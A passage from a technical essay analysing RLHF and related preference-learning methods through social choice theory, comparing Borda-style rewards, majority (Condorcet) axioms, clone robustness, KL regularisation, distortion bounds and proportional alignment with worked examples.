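where $a$ is the amount by which each majority exceeds one half, and $s$ is the share of samples that come from the latest model. (The rest are an even mix of the three responses.) Here $a$ is 1/6. With a fixed reference and only the model's own samples, it oscillates when $\lambda$ is below about 0.096. Taking half the samples from the even mix lowers the threshold to 0.048. Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences. In this example it requires $\lambda$ to be above about 0.14, so it is somewhat cautious.

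A test of the theory applied the update formula 3,000 times to preferences derived from HelpSteer, with four responses to each prompt. On the 118 cyclic prompts, the fluctuations grew on average as the reference followed the model more closely, or as stronger optimisation and the model's own samples reinforced each other. On the 4,924 strongly transitive prompts, the same changes drove the model towards a single answer.

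These experiments iterated an equation rather than training a language model. They also left out the prompts that were neither cyclic nor strongly transitive, so we don't know how often better sampling would recover a Condorcet winner on real data.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words, and this also changes the mix of sampled answers. Suppose the samples include three wordings of blue, three of red and one of green, all equally common. People don't care about the wording, and nobody likes green best. Green makes up 14% of the samples, so blue wins. If the developer adds a second, nearly identical wording of green, green's share rises to 25% and red wins.

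*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes a condition to rule this out. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if adding a near-copy of an existing response changes every reward by an amount that shrinks to zero as the copy gets closer to the original. Closeness is measured by the distance between the two responses' features, and the condition assumes that people value similar responses similarly. The standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a small penalty on the squares of the rewards, fails this condition.

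Their remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For example, if the space is a unit square and the dataset has responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) leaves the first two with about 0.34 and 0.24, while the third and its copy share the remaining 0.42, so the duplicated answer's total influence hardly changes. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit satisfies their condition.

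Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the problem with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained reward models on two datasets, one of which contained extra near-copies of answers. With the standard loss, adding the near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, while with the weighted loss the average rewards stayed roughly the same. They note that real answers to this prompt might not divide so neatly into topics, and that the case study doesn't show how common the problem is.

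Robustness to clones doesn't make the reward follow majorities. The weighted fit still ranks responses by a Borda score, with alternatives drawn in proportion to their weights. These weights depend on the responses' features, not on anyone's preferences, so the result that no fixed distribution always works applies to them too. If blue, red and green each take up a third of the space, the weighted fit ranks red first however many wordings of each colour the dataset contains. In the case with three wordings each of blue and red and one of green, the weighting would move the majority's favourite out of first place.

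Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that they satisfy *cloning-consistency*, meaning that adding copies of a response splits its probability among the copies and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. In the colour example, the maximal lottery gives blue all the probability however many copies of green there are.

### What the penalty can and cannot change

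Developers use regularisation (restraints such as the KL penalty) to prevent over-optimisation, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It can also limit the damage from a bad ranking, because it weakens the reward's influence on the model, including the influence of the reward's mistakes.

The penalty can't correct the ranking, though. RLHF multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, which is always larger for the response with the higher reward. In the colour example with equal sampling, red's reward is about 0.31 above blue's, so training multiplies the odds of red against blue by 1.36 at $\lambda = 1$ and by 1.03 at $\lambda = 10$. A penalty strong enough to make the error negligible also removes most of what the model learned from the comparisons, including that people dislike green.

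The reference policy can put the majority's favourite ahead. Suppose the supervised stage learned from answers written by the five people, each giving their favourite colour. The reference policy then answers blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Although red has the higher reward, the trained model answers blue more often whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.75, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ it answers red 93% of the time. A reference policy that favoured red would make the reversal worse, so this protection depends on who wrote the examples and what the original model tended to output.

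*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves that regularisation with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy improves the axiomatic properties of the maximal lottery, also called the von Neumann winner. The Borda rule still fails key axioms with the penalty. The paper presents this difference as a principled reason to prefer practical methods that correspond to the von Neumann winner over the standard RLHF objective.

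An example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) shows one way a penalty can help. Two of three voters prefer the first of two options, so the maximal lottery gives the second option no probability. Adding a third option then creates a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. The second option's probability has risen because another option was added, which violates a condition called *regularity*.

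With a penalty towards an even-handed reference, the second option has some probability before the third is added. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it has about 16%, so it still gains probability when the third option is added. When $\lambda$ is above about 0.24, it starts with more than 1/3 of the probability, and adding that option lowers its share, as regularity requires.

A penalty can also make the outcome less sensitive to small errors. Without one, blue gets all the probability if 51% prefer it and none if 49% do. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of game to compare AI agents. It shows that with a suitable penalty there is only one equilibrium, which changes gradually as the estimated preferences change. This is useful when labels are scarce, because a few votes can then reverse a narrow majority.

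Not every property improves, however. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives the equilibrium with a KL penalty as

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,B_\pi(y)/\lambda}$$

This is the IPO formula with the model's own answers as the alternatives. It is also the result of training IPO on the model's own samples with a fixed reference, if training converges. The table shows the formula's solution for the colour example with a reference that favours no colour. These figures are illustrations, not published results.

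| KL coefficient | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.43 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When $\lambda$ is above about 0.43, the penalty keeps green above 20% of the model's answers, and red comes out ahead of blue. So a method built to respect the Condorcet winner can also fail to rank it first if the penalty is strong. Unlike in RLHF, though, stronger optimisation helps the majority here. In RLHF with the same reference, red leads at every value of $\lambda$, and its lead grows as $\lambda$ falls.

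### Coarse and rich features

A reward model can't give different scores to two responses with the same embedding, or list of features, so the embedding determines which disagreements the model can represent. Dong and colleagues argue that richer embeddings therefore have a drawback as well as a benefit.

Their first example is a cycle like that of Ana, Bob and Carla, in which each response beats the next with two-thirds of the vote. An embedding that merges two of the responses hides the cycle, but the model then wrongly predicts an even split between those two. An embedding that separates all three removes this error, but the model still can't fit the votes, because the three score differences around the cycle always add up to zero. To match the votes, they would have to add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08.

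In general, let $p$ be the true share of people who prefer one response to another, and let $\tilde p$ be the average of this share over all pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from it. The *excess loss* is the amount by which the Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every true share. Dong and colleagues split it exactly into two parts:

$$L(r) - L^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

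Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two rewards. The first part is the *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different responses as the same and is zero if the embedding distinguishes them all. The second is the *agreement cost*, which comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single set of scores and is zero if the embedding represents all responses identically.

The same trade-off appears in the colour example, even though it has no majority cycle. The next table, also illustrative, gives the best Bradley-Terry fit for each way of merging the colours when labellers compare all three pairs equally often.

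| What the embedding distinguishes | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.244 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| Blue from the other two | 0.231 | 0 | Blue |
| Red from the other two | 0.190 | 0 | Red |
| Green from the other two | 0.116 | 0 | Blue and red tie |
| All three colours | 0 | 0.111 | Red |

Coarse features can help or harm the majority, depending on which responses they merge. If they merge red and green, red's wins over green don't raise its reward, and blue wins. If they merge blue and green, red wins because its 40% against blue and 100% against green average 70%. The only embedding that ranks blue alone in first place has the second-highest loss, so a developer who chose features by model fit would not pick it.

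Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on three collections of human preferences. Jester contains ratings of jokes, Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains judgements of multi-turn conversations with language models. They represented the items with pretrained text encoders, varied how many dimensions the reward model could use, and fitted one score to each group of items with the same embedding. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. For MT-Bench, the only collection that concerns language-model responses, Dong and colleagues say only that this may be the case.

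The decomposition alone doesn't explain that intermediate minimum. A reward model with richer features can give the same scores as one with coarser features, so its best possible loss on the same data can't be higher. If the total rises with the number of dimensions, there must be another cause, such as training that stops before it finds the best scores. On new data, a richer model could also do worse because it fitted noise. A rising agreement cost therefore doesn't by itself justify coarse features. It mainly reflects how much disagreement a single score leaves unresolved once the model's features can represent that disagreement.

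Developers often train the embedding and the reward together, then use the reward to change which responses the model produces. Dong and colleagues prove that this process doesn't guarantee a good balance between the two kinds of loss. In their simulation on artificial data, the total excess loss rose over ten rounds. They also show that the process can settle only when all the responses still in use have the same reward. They consider this outcome degenerate because the reward no longer ranks anything, but it needn't be bad for the majority, since a model that always answered blue would meet the condition.

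Richer features also don't rule out a separate failure, in which shared parameters make the reward contradict a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* gives a counterexample for a polynomial reward of degree $d$ that uses $d(d+1) + 2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. This construction needs more responses when the reward is more flexible, but a language model can easily generate that many.

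## Is agreement with the majority the right standard?

Changing the sampled responses, the penalty or the features can limit harm only if overruling a majority is harmful. Perhaps the majority axioms don't measure what makes an assistant good. In the colour example, nobody ranks red last, but two of the five people rank blue last. If a good assistant gives answers that nearly everyone can accept, or that benefit people most on average, RLHF may be right to choose red.

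### How rankings can show strength of preference

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) makes this case for the Borda rule in general. It argues against independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that RLHF violates when the presence of green puts red ahead of blue.

The usual reason for the condition is to prevent vote-splitting. In Maskin's example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio. Another 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, Trump gets the most first-place votes because Rubio takes votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

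Maskin argues that the condition is stronger than it needs to be to prevent vote splitting, and that it stops a voting rule from reflecting how strongly people feel. His example has the same rankings as the colour example, but with groups of 55% and 45% instead of 60% and 40%. The smaller group ranks red first, green second and blue last. Green's position between the other two suggests that this group sees a large difference between red and blue. The larger group ranks blue and red next to each other, which suggests a smaller difference. No one ranks green first, so it doesn't split the vote and only provides information about how strongly each group feels.

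The inference assumes that an observer has no prior reason to expect any option to be better than another, so each of a person's three utility levels is equally likely to belong to any option. The gap between the highest and lowest levels is always larger than the gap between neighbouring levels, so the expected difference between two options is larger when the person ranks the third between them. For example, if the levels are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected difference is 0.5 when the third option lies between the two and 0.25 when it doesn't. If red is chosen over blue, blue's three supporters then lose an expected total of 0.75, while the other two people gain 1.

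Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, under which the collective ranking of two options may change only if some voter changes how they order the two or how many options they place between them. Assuming a continuum of voters, he proves that the Borda rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition together with several much less controversial ones, such as treating all voters and all options equally. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters, using a new axiom that limits how much a small change in preferences can affect the outcome.

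So there is a principled argument for the rule that RLHF approximates, but rankings show only roughly how strong people's preferences are. Suppose we scale each person's utilities so that their favourite colour is worth 1 and their least favourite 0. Blue's average is then 0.6. If blue's supporters, who like green least, value red at $s$, red's average is $(3s+2)/5$. Red, the Borda winner, is therefore the better choice on average whenever $s$ exceeds one third.

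Inferring how strongly people prefer one option to another from the number of options they rank between them is also less reliable in RLHF than in an election. If a model generates ten wordings of green, the people who like blue least will place ten responses between red and blue instead of one. They don't feel any more strongly than before, but the Borda rule treats them as if they do. Maskin's argument assumes that the observer can't distinguish the options in advance, which isn't true of a developer who can see that the ten responses are near-copies.

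### Majority will, compromise and blandness

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. It tends to choose a compromise that no group strongly objects to and to rank divisive responses lower. Majority rule often does the same, though. Foley and Maskin (2025) defend Condorcet voting for political elections, partly because it favours compromise. (Maskin thus supports the Borda rule in one work and majority rule in the other, for different purposes.)

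In their first example, 45% of voters rank the candidates right, centre, left, 25% rank them centre, right, left, and 30% rank them left, centre, right. The centre candidate beats the right-wing one by 55% to 45% and the left-wing one by 70% to 30%. The Borda rule also elects the centre candidate, with 225 points to the right-wing candidate's 215 and the left-wing candidate's 160. As with short, medium and long answers, pairwise majority voting and the Borda rule can pick different winners only if a majority ranks one of the two ends first.

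Foley and Maskin think the majority should prevail in such a case, because following its will is a basic democratic principle. They acknowledge that the Borda rule accounts for intensity and always produces a winner, but object that it encourages strategic voting, such as the false reports that would let blue's supporters win.

A simulation by Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, gives some support to this objection. Using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, they calculated how much a group with the same favourite could raise that film's probability by misreporting its preferences. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under RLHF without a penalty and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Paid labellers have little reason to coordinate this way, but users who rate a public chatbot's answers might.

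The argument that the majority should decide is harder to apply to language models. An election produces one result that binds everyone, so the losers need a reason to accept it. A language model can give one person a long explanation and another person a short one. The argument is stronger when a developer has to set one policy for everyone, such as whether the model should refuse a certain kind of request.

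Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that the Borda rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This criticism concerns quality rather than legitimacy. Suppose people ask for a poem, and a share $q$ of them rank a distinctive poem first, a bland one second and a clumsy one third. The rest rank the bland poem first, the clumsy one second and the distinctive one last. The Borda rule picks the bland poem whenever $q$ is below two-thirds.

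If the distinctive poem is worth 1 to its admirers and 0 to everyone else, while the bland one is worth 0.5 to everybody, their average values are $q$ and 0.5. When $q$ is between one half and two-thirds, the Borda rule rejects a poem that is both more popular and better on average. It overestimates how much the minority dislikes that poem because they happen to rank the clumsy one between the other two. So the same feature of the rule can protect people from an answer they hate or deprive most people of one they love, and we can't tell which is happening from comparisons alone.

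### Why comparisons cannot reveal average utility

Gölz and colleagues test methods directly by the average utility they deliver. Each person in their model values every response between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses with probability

$$P_i(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z))\big)$$

where $u_i$ is that person's utility and the *choice sharpness* $\eta$ determines how reliably people pick the response they value more.

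If this probability increased linearly with the difference in utility, vote shares would reveal average utilities. But the logistic curve flattens as the difference grows. At $\eta = 10$, doubling the difference from 0.5 to 1 hardly changes a person's votes, since it only raises how often they choose the better response from 99.3% to 99.995%.

Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a population in which every pairwise vote is tied. A small minority values one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everybody else values it at 0 and each of the others at a tiny amount, say 0.02. With $\eta = 10$, the votes are tied if the minority makes up about 9% of people. The special response then has an average utility of about 0.091, five times the 0.018 of any other, but a method that uses only the votes can't identify it.

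Even unlimited data doesn't solve this problem if each person makes only one comparison. Many comparisons from the same person would reveal that person's utilities, up to an added constant. With a few comparisons per person, a sophisticated method might learn something from how each person's answers relate to one another, but the Borda rule and maximal lotteries ignore this information.

### How much average utility can RLHF lose?

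*Distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that a method may deliver only a third of what was possible. Without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of exactly

$$K = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when choices are sharp. No method can guarantee less when each person makes one comparison. RLHF's distortion is at most $K^2$, and for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$. It therefore lies somewhere between order $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$.

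| Choice sharpness | How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof also explains the difference between the methods. For any two responses, or distributions over responses, the vote share limits how far apart their average utilities $U$ can be:

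$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\leq\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,U(y) - \big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(z)$$

Let $y$ be the Nash model's answer and $z$ the response with the highest average utility. The Nash model gets at least half the vote against every opponent, so the left side can't be negative, and rearranging gives $U(z)/U(y) \leq K$. The Borda winner may lose its direct comparison with $z$. We know only that it does at least as well as $z$ against the mix of sampled responses, so the proof has to compare both the Borda winner and $z$ with that mix, and the factor $K$ enters twice.

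A Condorcet winner also gets at least half the vote against every opponent, so the bound of $K$ applies to it too. This weakens the defence of RLHF that average utility matters more than majority rule, because respecting majorities comes with the better guarantee on average utility.

Maskin considers what an observer should *expect* when all the options look alike in advance, whereas distortion measures the worst case across populations. In the colour example, both support choosing red. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1 as before, blue's average is 0.6 and red's lies between 0.4 and 1. If red is chosen, blue's average is therefore at most 1.5 times as high, while if blue is chosen, red's could be up to 1.67 times as high.

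The table also shows that RLHF is nearly as good as any method when people choose unreliably. Their mistakes reveal how strongly they feel, because they make fewer when the difference matters more to them. If $\eta$ is about 1, RLHF's failure to follow the majority matters little by the standard of average utility, even in the worst case. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers doesn't establish whether $\eta$ is about 1, because it doesn't separate careless mistakes from differences in preference.

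Distortion has its own weaknesses as a standard. In the older version of the theory, people always choose the response they prefer, and both the Borda rule and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. The best deterministic rule is then plurality voting, which social choice theorists generally reject. Gölz and colleagues consider this one of the theory's unnatural recommendations. To avoid it, they assume that people don't always choose the response they prefer.

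### When the model must stay near its reference policy

RLHF's guarantee gets much worse when the model must stay within a certain KL divergence of its reference policy. Gölz and colleagues measure distortion here against the best policy within the same limit. Nash learning still has a distortion of $K$, but RLHF's distortion grows at least exponentially in $\eta$.

The proof uses three responses. Nearly everyone values response C at 1, A at $1/\eta$ and B at 0, while a tiny minority values B at 1 and the others at 0. A and B are almost always compared with C, which beats both. With $\eta = 10$, a member of the majority chooses A over C about 0.012% of the time and B over C about 0.005% of the time, so the majority's votes hardly differ between A and B. If 3 people in 10,000 belong to the minority, their votes give B a higher reward than A, although A's average utility is more than 300 times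 B's.

This does no harm if the model can answer C. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces C and produces A and B equally often. A limit that lets the model choose freely between A and B may still keep it from choosing C. After RLHF, the model then answers B almost every time.

The example depends on labellers seeing responses very different from those the reference policy produces. In InstructGPT, most of the compared responses came from supervised models, so this mismatch was probably much smaller. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses are drawn from the reference policy itself, a case where they know only the lower bound of about $\eta$. If developers don't draw the two responses in a comparison independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, even at a fixed $\eta$.

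These results are all worst cases, and they don't measure how much average utility a real model loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They fitted a separate set of preferences to each person in four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, and calculated the welfare that different rules would produce. A random dictatorship, which pooled RLHF resembles under their assumptions, can do arbitrarily badly in theory but lost only a limited share of the best possible average welfare in these data. The worst case requires a few people with very strong preferences opposing a large majority with weak ones, and the researchers did not find that pattern.

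Despite its average performance, RLHF left some of the 2,387 annotators of language-model responses worse off than if the model had chosen between the two options at random. The rule that maximised average utility did the same, so a better average would not have removed this problem. These estimates use the same linear model of utility as the researchers' theory, with only 15 features for the language-model responses.

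An egalitarian might also reject average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian prefers the first response. One comparison per person isn't enough to tell the two apart, because each gets half the votes. Two comparisons per person can be enough under suitable assumptions.

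### Different answers for different groups

The bounds above assume that everyone receives answers from the same distribution. However, a chatbot with user accounts often has information about who is asking. Suppose half of users value only response A and the other half value only response B. No single distribution can give them an average utility above 0.5, but a model that has each user's preference as input can reach 1.

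*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the theory to this case. The developer lists groups in advance, and a user may belong to several. If each group had its own model, it would be unclear which one should answer a user in several groups, and training a model for every combination of groups would divide the data too finely. The paper's method instead maintains a distribution for each group and combines the distributions of the groups a user belongs to. With enough data, it achieves the optimal distortion $K$ in every group at once, using one comparison per person.

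In the worst case this is no better than $K$, because group membership may be unrelated to what people like. But if nearly all members of a group have the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

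Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than producing open-ended text, and the developer must choose the groups and know who belongs to them. But the result changes what we should require of a method. In the colour example, a model that knew each person's favourite could answer blue to three people and red to the other two. The dispute between Borda and majority rule matters only when the model can't tell users apart or has a reason to treat them alike.

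### Should the model give the majority's answer every time?

A model can satisfy every majority axiom and still ignore the minority, as in preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model should preserve differences of opinion because it produces a distribution of answers rather than a single winner. They propose three axioms.

The first is *preference matching*. If some distribution $p$ satisfies

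$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+p(z)} = P(y \succ z)$$

for every pair of responses, the method must return it. When 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, this means giving A 60% of the time. Such a distribution exists exactly when the Bradley-Terry model fits the population. RLHF satisfies the axiom, but only in the sense that the fitted rewards imply the right probabilities. Under strong optimisation, the trained model still gives A nearly every time.

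The second axiom, *preference equivalence*, requires equal probabilities for responses that are equally preferred. In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, each colour must get one third. Read literally, the formal definition makes any two responses equally preferred, because swapping their names and then swapping them back always restores the original rankings. The sensible reading is that two responses are equivalent if some renaming of the responses turns one into the other without changing the collection of rankings as a whole. Fitted rewards satisfy this version if labellers compare all pairs equally often.

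*Group preference matching*, the third axiom, covers populations that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit. The population is divided into groups that the model does fit, and the target is the average of the groups' matching distributions, weighted by group size. Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF fails this axiom, and suggest approximating the target by the share of people who rank each response first. In the colour example, the target is 60% blue and 40% red, but RLHF answers red more often than blue even at $\lambda = 1$.

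Xiao and colleagues also state that every valid way of dividing people into groups leads to the same target. A small example seems to contradict this. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Every pair of responses is tied, so treating both people as one group gives each response one third. Treating each person as a separate group gives A and C one half each and B zero. Preference matching requires the first result and matching first-choice shares requires the second, so a method can't always do both.

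Six people who each hold a different one of the six possible rankings would also produce a tie on every pair, but one third of them would rank each response first. A method that sees only pairwise vote shares therefore can't recover the shares of first choices. Kim and colleagues make this point in general and propose a weaker standard, *population-proportional alignment*. It requires

$$\pi(y) \;\geq\; \alpha\, w(y)$$

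for every response $y$, where $w(y)$ is the share of people who rank it first and $\alpha$ is a positive number that may depend on the profile. A value of 1 means exact proportionality. RLHF and Nash learning both fail the standard for every $\alpha$ when they have no penalty, because a 51% majority is enough for either to give its answer every time.

No method can satisfy both proportionality and a version of Condorcet consistency that requires the winner to get all the probability, because the minority's favourite would then get none. So although RLHF fails proportionality as well as the majority axioms, proportionality gives no reason to prefer a method that satisfies those axioms.

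Kim and colleagues propose giving each response a probability proportional to its vote share against its strongest rival. That share is an upper limit on the proportion of people who could rank the response first, because anyone who does so also prefers it to the rival. In the colour example, the shares are 60% for blue, 40% for red and zero for green, so the method matches people's first choices exactly, although it doesn't do so in general.

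Proportionality usually lowers the win rate. In the test with films, RLHF won 77.8% of comparisons with random recommendations but had an $\alpha$ of zero, while the proportional method won 59.9% and had an $\alpha$ of 0.49. The differences were smaller when the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on ordinary instructions. For groups that wanted different levels of expertise, direct preference optimisation had a win rate of 77.0% and an $\alpha$ of 0.13, compared with 76.1% and 0.14 for the proportional method. These figures are rather noisy because an AI model supplied the preferences and classified the answers.

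Another reason not to copy the population's proportions is that doing so satisfies fewer users than always giving the majority's answer. If 60% of users want A and the rest want B, a model that answers A at random 60% of the time and B otherwise gives a user the answer they want with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Always answering A would satisfy 60%. Random variety helps people who can ask again, and it spreads satisfaction more evenly over many requests, but it doesn't match each answer to the person who wants it. If one answer is wrong, copying the proportions would also make the model give that answer as often as people prefer it.

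### Which standards excuse RLHF?

Maskin's condition gives the clearest justification for RLHF. If strength of preference matters and an option's place in people's rankings is a fair guide to it, RLHF is right to choose red rather than blue. This argument also requires a balanced set of comparisons, which developers can't assume when a model generates the alternatives. Average utility gives a weaker justification. It supports the Borda winner in many plausible cases and comes close to fully justifying RLHF when people choose unreliably. When people choose reliably, though, Nash learning has the better guarantee, and a KL limit can make RLHF's much worse.

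The standards for distributions mostly count against RLHF, particularly under strong optimisation. They also count against always following the majority, so someone who cares most about minorities has little reason to make RLHF Condorcet-consistent. For matters of taste, finding out what each user wants would do more good than either repair. For a rule that must be the same for everyone, the majority axioms are still largely convincing, and RLHF's failure to meet them remains a real objection.
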